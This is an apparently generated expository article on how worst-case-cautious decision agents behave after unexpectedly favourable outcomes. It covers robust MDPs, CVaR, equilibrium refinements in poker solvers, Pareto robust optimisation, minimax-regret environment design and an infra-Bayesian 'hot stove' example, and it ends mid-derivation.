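# How cautious AI agents behave after unexpectedly favorable outcomes, and how to test it

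## Worst-case caution and what good luck means

A worst-case agent is a decision-making program that ranks its options by their worst possible outcomes, whereas an ordinary agent ranks them by their average outcomes. Designers use the worst-case rule when a failure would be much worse than a missed gain, or when they have too little data to trust an average. The theory concerns what the agent secures when events go against it, so a good worst-case score doesn't show how the agent will behave when events go better than that.

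The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards. The *agent* chooses actions, and the *environment* is everything those actions affect. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes the standard model. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent picks an action and receives a numerical reward, and fixed probabilities determine the next state. A *policy* is a rule for what the agent does after every possible history, including histories that never occur. The *return* is the total reward over a run. Theorists often shrink later rewards by a constant factor per step, so that an endless run still has a finite total, and they compare policies by expected return, which is the average return over all chance outcomes.

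A two-step example illustrates these terms. Nature, the field's name for whatever the agent does not control, first gives a windfall of 0 or 10. The agent sees the amount and then either touches a hot stove, which lowers its payoff by 1, or leaves it alone, which doesn't change its payoff. (The stove comes from *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, a forum post in which an agent responds to unexplained good luck by burning its hand.) The agent has four deterministic policies.

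| Policy | Return without windfall | Return with windfall | Guarantee | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never touch | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Touch only after the windfall | 0 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Touch only without the windfall | −1 | 10 | −1 | 1 |
| Always touch | −1 | 9 | −1 | 1 |

A policy's *guarantee* is its lowest return across the allowed environments, here the smaller of two. "Never touch" and "touch only after the windfall" both guarantee 0, and no policy guarantees more. But touching after the windfall gives up 1 whenever the windfall comes, and an agent that considers only guarantees has no reason to avoid that loss.

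*Regret*, which measures how much worse a policy does than the best policy for the same environment, does separate the two policies. But low regret is not always achievable, which is partly why people still use guarantees. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example with two environments. In the first, one opening move leads to the best outcome forever and another leads to the worst outcome forever. In the second, the moves are swapped, so no policy has low regret in both.

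### Three sources of caution

The most literal form of caution is to plan for the worst case over a set of environments. Suppose an engineer has estimated the transition probabilities from a limited record. The engineer gathers all the probabilities that fit the record reasonably well into an "uncertainty set" instead of trusting the estimates. The agent then looks for the policy π that maximizes the minimum of R(π, P), where R is the expected return and P ranges over the set. People often picture an adversary who picks the worst P.

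*Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) describes such a decision maker as "risk neutral but ambiguity averse". The agent averages over chance within any one environment and is pessimistic only about which environment it is in. An urn example that Daniel Ellsberg made famous in 1961 shows the effect, and *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) uses it to introduce the subject. The urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black and yellow in unknown proportions. A bet that pays 1 on red is worth 1/3. A bet that pays 1 on black could be worth anything from 0 to 2/3, so a worst-case agent values it at 0 and chooses red, although it has no evidence that black balls are rarer.

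An agent with this kind of pessimism can still learn from what it sees. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, one action leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 and the other leads to a state that gives nothing. The agent does not know which is which, and it returns to the start after each visit. A policy that cannot use its history does best by tossing a coin every time. A policy that can use its history does better by tossing a coin once, then repeating the action if it was rewarded and switching if it was not. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the first policy guarantees an expected total reward of about 2.4 and the second about 4.3, while an agent that knew the environment from the start would get 4.7. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, update the set of possible environments as evidence comes in. Their agent adds world-models to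 the set, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, say 95 percent, and plans for the worst of them.

Putting weight on the worst runs differs in that it requires no doubt about the environment. The usual measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over a set fraction of runs, the worst ones. *ReLU to the Rescue* (2023) reviews it among other risk-averse methods. In *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019) consider such measures more suitable than the plain average for many high-stakes uses. Suppose the agent by the stove knows that the windfall comes in half of all runs. "Never touch" averages 5 and "touch only after the windfall" averages 4.5. Over the worst half of runs, both average 0, since none of those runs contains a windfall. Over the worst three quarters, which include some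 windfall runs, they average about 3.3 and 3. So how much an agent's conduct after good luck affects its CVaR depends on the fraction the designer chooses.

The two forms are mathematically related. *ACReL* (Godbout and Raparthy, 2021) trains a policy against an adversary that disturbs the transitions within a fixed budget. It proves that the closer the policy and adversary come to equilibrium, the closer the policy comes to the CVaR optimum, at a risk level that depends on the budget.

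Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent from a fixed record of past behavior, so the agent cannot check a promising estimate by trying it out. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, show why overestimating a policy's value does more harm than underestimating it. Their bound on the agent's regret has two parts. The first is small if there is at least one good policy that the agent does not badly underestimate. The second is the largest overestimate of *any* policy, good or bad. Among thousands of policies that the record barely covers, some estimate is almost sure to be inflated, and an agent that picks the policy with the highest estimate will tend to pick an inflated one.

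The remedy is to subtract a penalty from each estimate that grows with the estimate's uncertainty. Buckman and colleagues accept that this produces more underestimates. The penalty applies to any action missing from the data, whether or not it is dangerous. If nobody in the data ever touched a stove, the agent will lower its estimate for touching even a cold one.

### Three kinds of good luck

Economists who study uncertainty divide it into three layers, and each layer has its own form of good luck. Formenti takes the division from Hansen and Marinacci (2016). *Risk* is uncertainty about outcomes when the decision maker trusts a single set of probabilities. *Ambiguity* is uncertainty about which model in a set is correct, assuming that one of them is. *Misspecification* is the possibility that no model in the set is correct.

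Under risk, good luck is a favorable outcome whose probability the agent already knew, such as winning a bet on red at roulette. Hansen and Sargent's *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* repeats an old comparison between roulette wheels, whose probabilities are known, and horse races, whose probabilities are not. A win at roulette gives the player no reason to change beliefs about the wheel. It may still change which bets are sensible, because the player can now afford a loss that would have been ruinous before the win.

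Under ambiguity, good luck means that the environment is milder than the worst case the agent assumed. For example, an urn that might have held no black balls turns out to hold 50. Good outcomes are then evidence about the environment, and an agent that sees enough of them has reason to be less cautious. A single black ball, drawn with replacement, rules out an urn with no black balls but not an urn with exactly one, so the worst case barely improves. It takes a long series of draws to make urns with few black balls implausible, and even then the agent can rule them out only if it considers how plausible each urn is.

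Sometimes no hypothesis explains the good event, as when the hand comes out of the urn holding a gold coin. This setting is called a *non-realizable* environment, which *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes as one that the agent does not or cannot consider possible at the start. Adding more hypotheses helps only to a limited extent because an agent cannot hold a complete model of a world bigger than itself, as *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* points out.

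Guarantees help little in this case because they cover only the environments in the set, and the true environment lies outside it. In *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025) call the ordinary worst-case rule neutral toward misspecification, since it takes the worst of the models in the set and gives no weight to the possibility that the set is wrong. Their own rule also considers models outside the set, with a penalty that grows with their distance from it. This protects against bad outcomes that the set leaves out, but the rule was not designed to guide an agent's behavior after good outcomes that the set leaves out.

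A windfall of 10 could be a coin flip with known odds, a sign that this environment is generous, or something the agent had no concept of, and it looks the same in all three cases. The appropriate change in belief ranges from none in the first case to rethinking the whole list of possibilities in the third. The penalty for touching the stove is 1 in every case.

### Three ways to go wrong

A *lucky state* is a situation the agent reaches only when events have gone better than its worst case, such as the moment after the windfall. An agent can fail in a lucky state in ways that have little in common and need different remedies.

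A *careless act* is an action after good luck that is worse than an available alternative and brings no compensating benefit. Touching the stove after the windfall qualifies. But an agent that touches the stove once to find out whether it is still hot may be gaining useful information, and an observer who sees only the burn cannot tell whether the act was careless. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives another example of the underlying pattern, in which one action leads to a rewarding state with probability ξ and another with probability 2ξ, where ξ may be anything from 0 to 0.5. The second action is better whenever ξ is above 0, but every policy has the same worst-case guarantee of 0 because neither action ever reaches the rewarding state when ξ = 0.

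*Excess caution* means giving up gains to guard against a danger that the evidence has made unlikely. Abate and colleagues give the example of a drone in uncertain wind. The wind does not depend on the drone's policy, so planning as though it did can be needlessly conservative. Some excess caution arises because many methods keep the computation manageable by letting the adversary choose the worst probabilities separately in each state. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) calls this potentially very conservative when the probabilities share common causes, as they do when one weather system governs the whole flight. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments by Gaskett (2003) in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. An agent that turned down a good bet may still have been right on the evidence it had, so a missed gain shows excess caution only if that evidence had already made the danger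 remote.

*Unlearning* is the loss of a good behavior because better-than-predicted results distort further training. It can happen only to an agent that is still learning. For example, the agent by the stove might expect a return of 0, receive the windfall, touch the stove during a random trial, and finish with 9. A crude learning rule that credits every action in a run with the run's total will make touching more likely, although the windfall alone raised the return. Many more runs would normally correct the mistake, because runs with a windfall and no burn finish with 10. A learner that sees few windfalls, or that stops exploring early, may never correct it.

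The evidence on these failures comes from proofs and thought experiments, simulations of small agents, training experiments, and observations of game programs and language models. Researchers have rarely tested for them directly by putting a cautious agent in a lucky state and scoring what it does, so much of what follows is inferred from studies with other aims.

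## Why a worst-case guarantee can leave actions after good luck undecided

Two policies for the agent by the stove guarantee 0, and under one of them the agent burns its hand after a windfall. Game theorists have studied such ties since the 1970s. Their results apply to worst-case agents because planning for the worst case amounts to playing against an opponent who picks the environment.

### Play after an opponent's mistake

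In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. A pair of strategies is a *Nash equilibrium* if neither player can gain by switching strategy alone. In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy is also worst-case optimal, because it secures the *value* of the game, which is the most a player can guarantee against any opponent.

Suppose the first player either stops, which ends the game with no money changing hands, or continues. If the first player continues, the second player either takes 5 from the first player or leaves the money alone. A sensible first player stops, so the value is 0. For the second player, "take" and "leave" have the same worst-case guarantee of 0, because the first player can always stop. "Stop" and "leave" also form an equilibrium, because the first player would gain nothing by continuing. But if the first player continues by mistake, a second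 player who leaves the money gives up 5.

In *Smoothing Method for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium*, Kroer, Farina and Sandholm (2017) use a game with the same structure, in which the second player also gives up 5. They explain that in branches that equilibrium play never reaches, an equilibrium strategy guarantees only the value of the game, so it may give back everything it gained from the opponent's mistake.

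In the stove example, the windfall plays the role of the mistake. An adversary trying to hurt the agent would never give it 10, so what the agent does after receiving 10 can't lower its guarantee unless it then loses more than 10. Touching the stove only reduces its return to 9, so touching the stove and avoiding it have the same guarantee. They would remain tied unless the burn took away more than 10 and pushed the return below 0. So the more an agent has gained by luck, the more it can lose without lowering its guarantee.

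### Breaking the tie with trembles

Kroer and colleagues summarize a method that Reinhard Selten proposed in 1975 to rule out such strategies. Selten imagined players whose hands tremble, so that they choose every available move with at least some small probability ξ and play can reach every branch of the tree. The theorist finds the equilibria of this altered game and accepts only the strategies they approach as ξ shrinks toward zero. These are called *extensive-form perfect equilibria*, where "extensive form" means a game written as a tree.

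In the game above, a first player with trembling hands continues with probability at least ξ. "Take" then earns the second player at least 5ξ on average, while "leave" earns 0, so only "take" is optimal.

Suppose the windfall in the stove example has a probability of at least e in every allowed environment. The worst case for "never touch" is a windfall probability of exactly e, which gives an average return of 10e. The worst-case averages for the other three policies are 9e for "touch only after the windfall", −1 + 11e for "touch only without the windfall", and −1 + 10e for "always touch". "Never touch" therefore has the highest worst-case average for every e between 0 and 1, however small.

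However, the winning margin is only e. If e is one in a million, the two leading policies differ by a millionth of a point, and a program that calculates to the nearest thousandth may return either. Bernasconi, Marchesi and Trovò (2022), in *Last-Iterate Convergence to Trembling-Hand Perfect Equilibria*, report the same difficulty in games. The trembles that would give an exact answer in one calculation are generally too small for standard optimization software to handle.

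It also matters whose mistakes a player allows for. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) gives an example with a single player, who can stay out and receive 1, or go in and choose again between 1 and 0. If the player never makes mistakes, going in is as good as staying out. A player who expects to make a mistake at the second choice with probability q > 0 values going in at 1 − q, and so stays out however small q is. Other refinements avoid this. In a *quasi-perfect* equilibrium, for example, players allow for their opponents' future mistakes but not their own.

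The earlier paper *Observable Perfect Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) objects to the assumption that every player trembles everywhere, meaning that they make every possible mistake with some small probability. Seeing an opponent make an irrational move shows that the opponent sometimes makes that move, but not that they sometimes make every other bad move. Ganzfried's rule therefore requires a positive probability only for the moves the player has observed, and the player recalculates after each new observation. In a simplified no-limit poker game, this rule selects a single equilibrium, whereas the older refinements leave a continuum of them, so trembles do not always break every tie. The two approaches agree in the stove example because the windfall is the only surprise.

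### What it costs to compute a refined strategy

A stricter refinement, *extensive-form proper equilibrium*, assumes that worse mistakes are rarer than smaller ones. If one move at a decision point has a lower expected payoff than another, its probability may be at most ε times as large. For three strictly ranked moves, the probabilities from best to worst can be in the proportion 1 to ε to ε². The refined strategy is again the limit as ε shrinks to zero.

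In 2026 Ganzfried proved that an exact equilibrium of this kind can be found in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the game's size. The result covers two-player zero-sum games in which players never forget what they have learned. The algorithm limits the probabilities at each decision point to mixtures of the orderings of 1, ε, ε² and so on. For m moves there are m! orderings, but Ganzfried expresses the same limits with only m² extra variables. The algorithm then finds the equilibrium by solving a system of linear constraints for a solution that stays valid for every sufficiently small ε.

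The last step determines what to do in situations that should never arise. In the example with the single decision maker, the probability of going in tends to zero, and so does the probability of going in and then choosing 1. These two limits alone don't determine what to do after going in. But the ratio of the second probability to the first tends to 1, so a player who does end up inside should choose 1. The algorithm calculates such ratios before it takes the limit, so its output covers every decision point.

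Trembles do not break the tie if a designer models the windfall as a chance event with probability zero, because only players tremble and chance events keep the probability the model gives them. Every action after the windfall then contributes nothing to the expected payoff. Ganzfried's algorithm still returns an action there, but Ganzfried does not claim that the action is rational. The tie can break only if the windfall is a move by the adversary or has some positive probability from the start.

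Ganzfried also lists polynomial-time results for eight other refinements, published from 2006 to 2023. So computation is not a major obstacle for a game small enough to store as a complete tree, but most interesting games are far bigger. Most of these results rely on linear programming, which Kroer and colleagues say has a practical limit of roughly 100 million positions, even for ordinary equilibria.

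### Refined strategies in card games

For larger games, researchers use iterative methods, which improve a strategy gradually. Kroer and colleagues added trembles to one of these methods and tested it on an enlarged version of Leduc hold'em, a small poker game used as a benchmark. The enlarged deck has five pairs of cards. Each player receives one private card and bets, then a shared card is revealed and the players bet again. A player whose card matches the shared card wins, and otherwise the higher card wins.

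They compared their solver with the same solver without trembles and with CFR+, a standard method for computing equilibria. For every decision point in the game, they assumed that play had reached it and calculated how much the player would gain by switching to the best continuation. The largest gain was about a hundred times greater for the two solvers without trembles than for theirs.

Tremble probabilities of 0.5 to 1 percent worked best. At 0.1 percent, the solver took a long time to improve at rarely reached points, and at 5 or 10 percent, the forced errors hurt its play. Early in the run, trembles hardly slowed the approach to an ordinary equilibrium. Later, the solver had to give up some strength against a perfect opponent to play better in rare situations.

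Bernasconi and colleagues avoid a fixed tremble by shrinking it during the calculation, and prove that their method approaches an exact extensive-form perfect equilibrium. They tested it on Leduc, the simpler poker game Kuhn, and the card game Goofspiel. Averaged over all decision points, the forgone gain was orders of magnitude smaller than with standard solvers. Against a perfect opponent, the new method was best in Kuhn, about level with the standard CFR solver in Leduc, and worse than both standard solvers in Goofspiel.

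These numbers show that ordinary solvers miss a lot of available value in situations they consider unlikely, but not how much of that value they miss after good luck. A player can reach a rare position through the opponent's blunder or their own, and both measures pool the two cases. The numbers also come from calculation rather than from matches against opponents who make mistakes.

Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) found in *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* that ties can worsen a player's results even against a perfect opponent. Strong poker programs calculate a rough strategy for the whole game in advance, called the *blueprint*, and then calculate a more careful strategy for the current part of the game during play. To ensure that the new strategy is no worse than the blueprint, many solve an artificial "gadget game". In one common version,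 the opponent can either enter the current part of the game or decline and collect what the blueprint would have conceded. Any strategy that gives the opponent no reason to enter is an optimal solution of this gadget game.

Their example is a coin-matching game. One player hides heads or tails. The other either guesses, winning 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, or forfeits and loses 1. Forfeiting is always the worst choice. Suppose the blueprint forfeits half the time and otherwise guesses heads. This blueprint is an optimal solution of the gadget game because the opponent gains nothing by entering. Careful recalculation may therefore return a strategy that still forfeits half the time.

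Entry never happens in the artificial model but may happen constantly in the real game. Similarly, a worst-case agent in a mild environment plans as though good events will not occur, then encounters them regularly.

Kubíček and colleagues also fix this with a tremble, but only at the point of entry. The simulated opponent enters each part of the game with a small probability proportional to how often the blueprint would lead there. They tested the method on Goofspiel, Leduc and Liar's dice, starting from 45 blueprints per game, 25 from partly trained solvers and 20 random. In some cases it cut *exploitability*, the amount a perfect opponent can gain beyond the value of the game, by more than half. Full convergence took more iterations, but stopping early did no worse than leaving the trembles out.

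Giving back a gift can also make sense. Kubíček and colleagues mention a 2017 method by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm that lets a program give back what the opponent lost through earlier mistakes, so that it has more freedom in choosing its strategy for the rest of the game. A player who accepts a smaller win in one branch for better play in another gets something in return, unlike a player who passes up 5 for nothing.

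### Plans that tie in robust optimization

Operations researchers face the same problem in robust optimization, where they look for the plan with the best worst case, even when there is no opponent. In 2014 Dan Iancu and Nikolaos Trichakis proposed *Pareto robust optimality*, a test for choosing among tied plans that, unlike trembles, requires no probabilities. *Pareto Adaptive Robust Optimality via a Fourier-Motzkin Elimination Lens* (Bertsimas, ten Eikelder and colleagues, 2022) restates the test. A worst-case optimal plan passes if no other worst-case optimal plan does at least as well in every scenario and better in at least one. "Touch only after the windfall" fails because "never touch" does equally well without a windfall and better with one.

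Bertsimas and colleagues found that some bad plans pass the test when part of the decision is made after new information arrives. They illustrate this with a simplified course of radiation therapy. Two regions of a tumor each need a dose between 50 and 60, and the doctor learns the exact needs only halfway through treatment. Both regions receive the same dose, so the total must meet the higher need. Each of the two treatment stages delivers between 20 and 40. Healthy tissue absorbs a fixed share of the total, so a lower total is better. The table gives the total dose under three plans.

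| Needs of the two regions | First dose 25, second adapted | First dose 35, second adapted | First dose 35, second always 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 50 and 55 | 55 | 55 | 60 |
| 50 and 50 | 50 | 55 | 60 |

All three plans tie in the worst case. The plan in the last column gives 60 even to a patient who turns out to need 50, which is clearly too cautious, but it still passes the original test. If the second dose cannot depend on the measurement, the total must be 60 in every scenario, and all ways of splitting it between the stages do equally well.

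A careful choice of second dose cannot make up for a first dose of 35. The second dose must be at least 20, so the total is at least 55 even if the measurement is favorable. The two-stage version of the test, *Pareto adaptive robust optimality*, compares first decisions together with the best rules for using the measurement. First doses from 20 to 30 pass, and higher ones fail. Bertsimas and colleagues focus on the first decision because a planner can often recalculate the second once the measurement arrives. Similarly, an agent that replans after a windfall can avoid the stove, but it cannot undo an earlier commitment that stops it from using the windfall.

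The two-stage idea came from a less simplified study of the same problem. *Adjustable robust treatment-length optimization in radiation therapy* (Ten Eikelder, Ajdari and colleagues, 2021) models how to adjust the number and size of treatment sessions after a mid-course measurement, and uses data from lung cancer patients in its experiments. Several plans were equally good in the worst case but differed in milder ones, so the researchers needed a way to choose among them.

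Bertsimas and colleagues generated 250 planning problems to find out how much such ties matter. In each one, a company decides which of 40 possible facilities to open before it knows the demand of 20 customers. Each customer will want between 8 and 12 units, and total demand will be at most 200. The company minimizes the combined cost of building and transport. The researchers first computed a worst-case optimal plan and then searched for one that no other worst-case optimal plan dominates.

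The two plans opened different facilities in 31 percent of the problems, typically differing in four facilities. In those problems, the refined plan cost less by a median of 1.5 percent and at most 4.5 percent in the scenario where the plans differed most. Over ten random scenarios, the median saving was about 0.6 percent, and the results ranged from a loss of 0.8 percent to a saving of 2.0 percent. Losses can occur because a plan that no other plan dominates can still cost more than the plan it replaces in some scenarios.

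Savings were much larger compared with a plan that set shipments by a fixed linear formula instead of the best response to actual demand. The median saving was 11.5 percent in the scenario where the two facility plans differed most. In this experiment, responding rigidly to favorable outcomes therefore cost far more than choosing the wrong one of the tied facility plans. Finding the first plan took about four minutes on average, and refining it took just over a minute more.

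Bertsimas and colleagues found ties particularly in problems that use whole numbers. They note that some problems have only one worst-case optimal plan, in which case the guarantee alone determines the choice.

### Robust dynamic programming

So far the worst-case agent has compared whole policies by a single number, the guarantee from the start. Many practical methods work differently. *Robust value iteration*, which Abate and colleagues describe, gives every state s its own worst-case value V(s) by repeating the calculation

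V(s) = max over actions of min over probabilities P of [reward + γ × average of V at the next state],

where γ is the factor that shrinks later rewards. (The formula is slightly simplified, since the method also allows the agent to randomize among actions.) The calculation covers every state, whether or not the adversary would ever let the agent reach it. In the state after the windfall, touching the stove has a value of −1 and leaving it alone has a value of 0. The agent leaves it alone, without any trembles.

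Robust value iteration thus prevents the careless act that the argument from game theory allows, if the calculation is exact. A close equivalent in game theory is *subgame-perfect* equilibrium, which requires sound play from every position onward. Kroer and colleagues note that this can be enough when the players see everything, but not when some information is hidden. Robust value iteration also requires that the adversary choose the probabilities separately in each state. If the probabilities in different states depend on one another, finding the best worst-case policy is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method is fast on all large problems.

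Letting the adversary choose separately in each state also makes the agent too cautious. The adversary can be as harsh after a hundred mild steps as at the start, so the agent never becomes less cautious.

Some actions still tie on their worst case even when every state has its own value. Abate and colleagues built a grid world in which the agent tries to reach a goal in as few steps as possible and sometimes slips, staying where it is. It can make each move in two ways. One has a fixed probability p of slipping, and the other has a probability somewhere between a smaller value q and p. The second is never worse and usually better, but both have the same worst case.

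On this problem, PRISM, a widely used program for analyzing such models, chose the better actions in 21 to 23 percent of states when the researchers listed those actions last, and in 85 to 90 percent when they listed them first. The resulting agent was provably optimal in the worst case, but its behavior in mild conditions depended largely on the order in which the actions were listed.

The proposed remedy is to find all the worst-case optimal actions, then run the program again on only those actions and pick the ones that do best in the best case. If this leaves a single policy, no other policy dominates it. A further check compares how quickly the expected return rises as conditions improve slightly from the worst case. In the grid worlds, the second run less than doubled the computing time, and the check on its own added less than 10 percent. Either one raised the share of better actions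 to 100 percent.

An agent that learns by trial and error has a harder task. It must experience every state to learn exact values, and training against an adversary may give it little experience of the states that follow good luck.

### Ties under minimax regret

Changing the objective can also break the tie. An agent that minimizes its largest regret leaves the stove alone, because a single policy is best in both environments. But when no policy is best in every environment, minimax regret also produces ties.

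Suppose the agent might instead face two identical-looking doors, one hiding a prize of 4 and the other hiding nothing. Tossing a coin to choose wins 2 on average, which is a regret of 2, and no policy can guarantee a smaller regret. Touching the stove after a windfall has a regret of 1. The largest regret is therefore 2 whether or not the agent touches the stove, so the objective no longer favors either policy.

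Researchers have seen this happen in trained agents. In *unsupervised environment design*, a second program, the adversary, generates practice environments, or "levels", for the agent. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) described the version in which the adversary looks for levels with high regret. It defines the solution as the set of all policies with the smallest worst-case regret, so policies can tie. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) still uses this setup as its starting point and restates its main advantage, which is that under certain conditions on the rewards, an agent in equilibrium with the adversary can solve every solvable level.

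*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows what can go wrong without those conditions. In its example, two T-shaped mazes look the same to the agent, but the goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. The reward is 1 for finding the goal and −1 for missing it. The agent can only guess, which leaves a regret of 1. In an ordinary maze the reward is at most 0.9, so even an agent that never finds the exit has a smaller regret there. An adversary that seeks high regret will therefore keep presenting the T-mazes, although the agent can learn nothing more from them, and the agent may never learn to solve ordinary mazes.

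*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) gives a formula that splits an agent's expected regret over a mixture of levels into its shortfall from the best single policy for that mixture and an *irreducible* part that remains even for that policy. In the T-mazes, all the remaining regret is irreducible. An adversary that sees only the total cannot tell whether an agent has more to learn.

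Beukman and colleagues tested the problem in a game with 64 levers, of which one is correct. The correct lever gives a reward of 1 and any other gives −1. The adversary can show or hide the answer, and hiding it makes the rewards and penalties ten times larger. When the answer is hidden, an agent can do no better than guess at random, which leaves a regret of about 19.7. An agent that sees the answer and still pulls a wrong lever has a regret of only 2. As the argument predicts, the standard regret-based method trained almost entirely on hidden answers. Its agent guessed as well as possible when the answer was hidden but failed when the answer was shown.

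This behavior is close to carelessness after good luck, since a visible answer is far better than the worst case. It results from both the tie and the training, because the objective allowed any behavior in the easy levels and the agent had almost no practice there to learn a good one.

A robotics experiment by Beukman and colleagues included one agent trained for worst-case return and another trained for minimax regret. In some levels, a simulated robot had to walk while disturbances distorted its movements. In others, it had to guess an arbitrary action for a large reward or penalty. The researchers then tested the robots without disturbances. The table shows the average return over ten training runs for four robot bodies. The last row shows the researchers' own method, ReMiDi.

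| Training method | Ant | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | −50 | −19 | 67 | 126 |
| Worst-case return | −49 | −16 | 86 | 148 |
| ReMiDi | 257 | 321 | 193 | 344 |

Both standard methods spent most of their training on the impossible guessing task, and their robots did badly in the calm conditions that should have been easiest.

A gap in the objective doesn't always lead to bad behavior. In another experiment, the adversary could blindfold the agent in a maze. The regret-based method trained its agent almost exclusively on blindfolded levels, but the agent still solved many ordinary mazes when it could see, because what it had learned while blindfolded carried over.

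ReMiDi breaks the ties in stages. It first trains an agent for minimax regret. It then fixes the agent's behavior in every history that could occur in the levels the adversary chose, removes those levels, and trains the agent's remaining behavior against a new adversary that searches for the highest regret among the levels that are left. In the example with the doors, the agent learns to toss the coin in the first stage and stops carelessly touching the stove in the second.

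Beukman and colleagues prove that each stage keeps the original bound on regret and never raises the worst regret among the levels that remain. In the lever game, ReMiDi guessed as well as the standard method when the answer was hidden and always pulled the correct lever when the answer was visible.

The proof assumes that every stage reaches equilibrium, which may not happen in training. The method also requires knowing whether a given history could have come from an earlier level. Beukman and colleagues could determine this exactly in their experiments, but they expect it to be impractical in many other settings. They designed their levels to contain a lot of irreducible regret, and they report that this kind of stagnation had not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that a single policy can do well on every level in many of those benchmarks. Another is that existing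 methods only estimate regret, and errors in the estimates keep the adversary from settling on levels where regret can't be reduced.

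## The hot stove argument about infra-Bayesian agents

So far the agent has mostly planned against a fixed set of environments. A learning agent starts with many hypotheses and gradually finds out which of them hold. In February 2023, David Matolcsi argued in the forum post *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* that, for one kind of learner, experience may not settle what the guarantee leaves open. In his example, an infra-Bayesian agent learns that a hot stove burns its hand. After enough good things happen that it can't explain, the agent is no longer guaranteed to stay away from the stove.

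Vanessa Kosoy, a founder of the theory, answered in the comments. Their exchange is one of the few in which researchers directly discuss agents acting carelessly after good luck.

### Laws and Murphy

An ordinary Bayesian learner works from a list of complete descriptions of the environment and shifts its belief toward the ones that predict well. The usual proofs that it will succeed assume the true description is on the list. Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy proposed infra-Bayesianism for the case where it isn't, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020).

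The hypotheses of an infra-Bayesian agent are *laws*. A law fixes some regularities of the environment, for example that every fourth observation is 0. It leaves everything else to Knightian uncertainty, which means that the agent assigns no probabilities to it and plans for the worst case. An imagined opponent called *Murphy* knows the agent's whole policy in advance and makes every choice that the law leaves open. Murphy plans for the long run, so he may give the agent good outcomes for a while if it learns something from them that will harm it more later.

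The simplest laws are *infra-bandits*, which limit the probabilities of the next observation separately for each action. In one of Matolcsi's examples, action X gives observation 1 with a probability between 17 and 31 percent, while action Y makes observations 2 and 3 equally likely. If observation 1 is by far the worst, the agent should choose X, because Murphy can raise the probability of observation 1 to at most 31 percent after X but to 100 percent after Y. Y allows this because observations 2 and 3 are still equally likely if both have probability zero.

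Matolcsi counts losses instead of rewards, discounts them by a factor of γ per turn, and scales the total so that losing 1 on every turn gives a total loss of 1. A policy's regret against a law is its expected loss when Murphy obeys only that law, minus the smallest expected loss any policy could achieve under that law. A good learner's regret against each law in its class must fall to zero as γ approaches 1. Raising γ effectively lengthens the agent's life, so its early experiments matter less.

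A simple learner achieves this for infra-bandits. It usually plays the action with the lowest average loss so far, and it tries the other actions at a rate that falls but never reaches zero. Suppose the law lets Murphy inflict a loss of at most 3 per turn on an agent that plays X. Then the average loss from X can't stay above 3, and the agent will drop any other action whose average stays above 3. Kosoy proved a similar result for a much larger class of laws. These laws have finitely many hidden states and let the agent get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent.

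Low regret protects the agent even in an environment that it can't fully model. If the best policy under a true law loses at most 3 per turn, a low-regret agent will lose little more than 3 per turn on average, however strange the environment is in other ways. But the agent can waste whatever it gains when events go better than the law requires, as with the windfall.

### A flaw that costs almost nothing

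Matolcsi's main example has two observations, 0 and 1, and two actions, X and Y. The agent loses 10 when it observes 1 and nothing when it observes 0. Playing Y, the equivalent of touching the stove, adds a loss of 1, and playing X adds none. In the real environment the observations don't depend on what the agent does, so it should always play X.

A policy could start with Y and keep playing it as long as the observations run 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, then switch permanently to X at the first break in the pattern. If the environment alternates forever, an agent following this policy loses 1 on every turn and gets nothing in return.

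An ordinary learner can have this flaw if all its hypotheses are plain bandits, in which each action has fixed outcome probabilities. A long alternating sequence is so unlikely under every such hypothesis that mistakes made during it hardly count. The trigger can also be looser than one exact sequence. The post describes a version that plays Y as long as, after n turns, the numbers of 0s and 1s differ by at most √n and at most √n pairs of neighboring observations are equal. A little random noise in the environment would therefore not prevent the mistakes.

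An infra-Bayesian agent still has the flaw, even though it prepares for an opponent, Murphy, who can produce any sequence that the law allows. The reason is different at each end of the range of laws. Suppose a law allows Murphy to set the probability of observation 1 anywhere between a and b.

If b is below 0.99, Murphy can't keep the pattern going for long. Each further pair of observations, a 0 followed by a 1, has a probability of at most 0.99. The agent pays 1 for each turn that the pattern lasts, so its regret is at most

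(1 − γ) × the sum over k of 0.99^k × (γ^(2k) + γ^(2k+1)) = (1 − γ²) / (1 − 0.99γ²).

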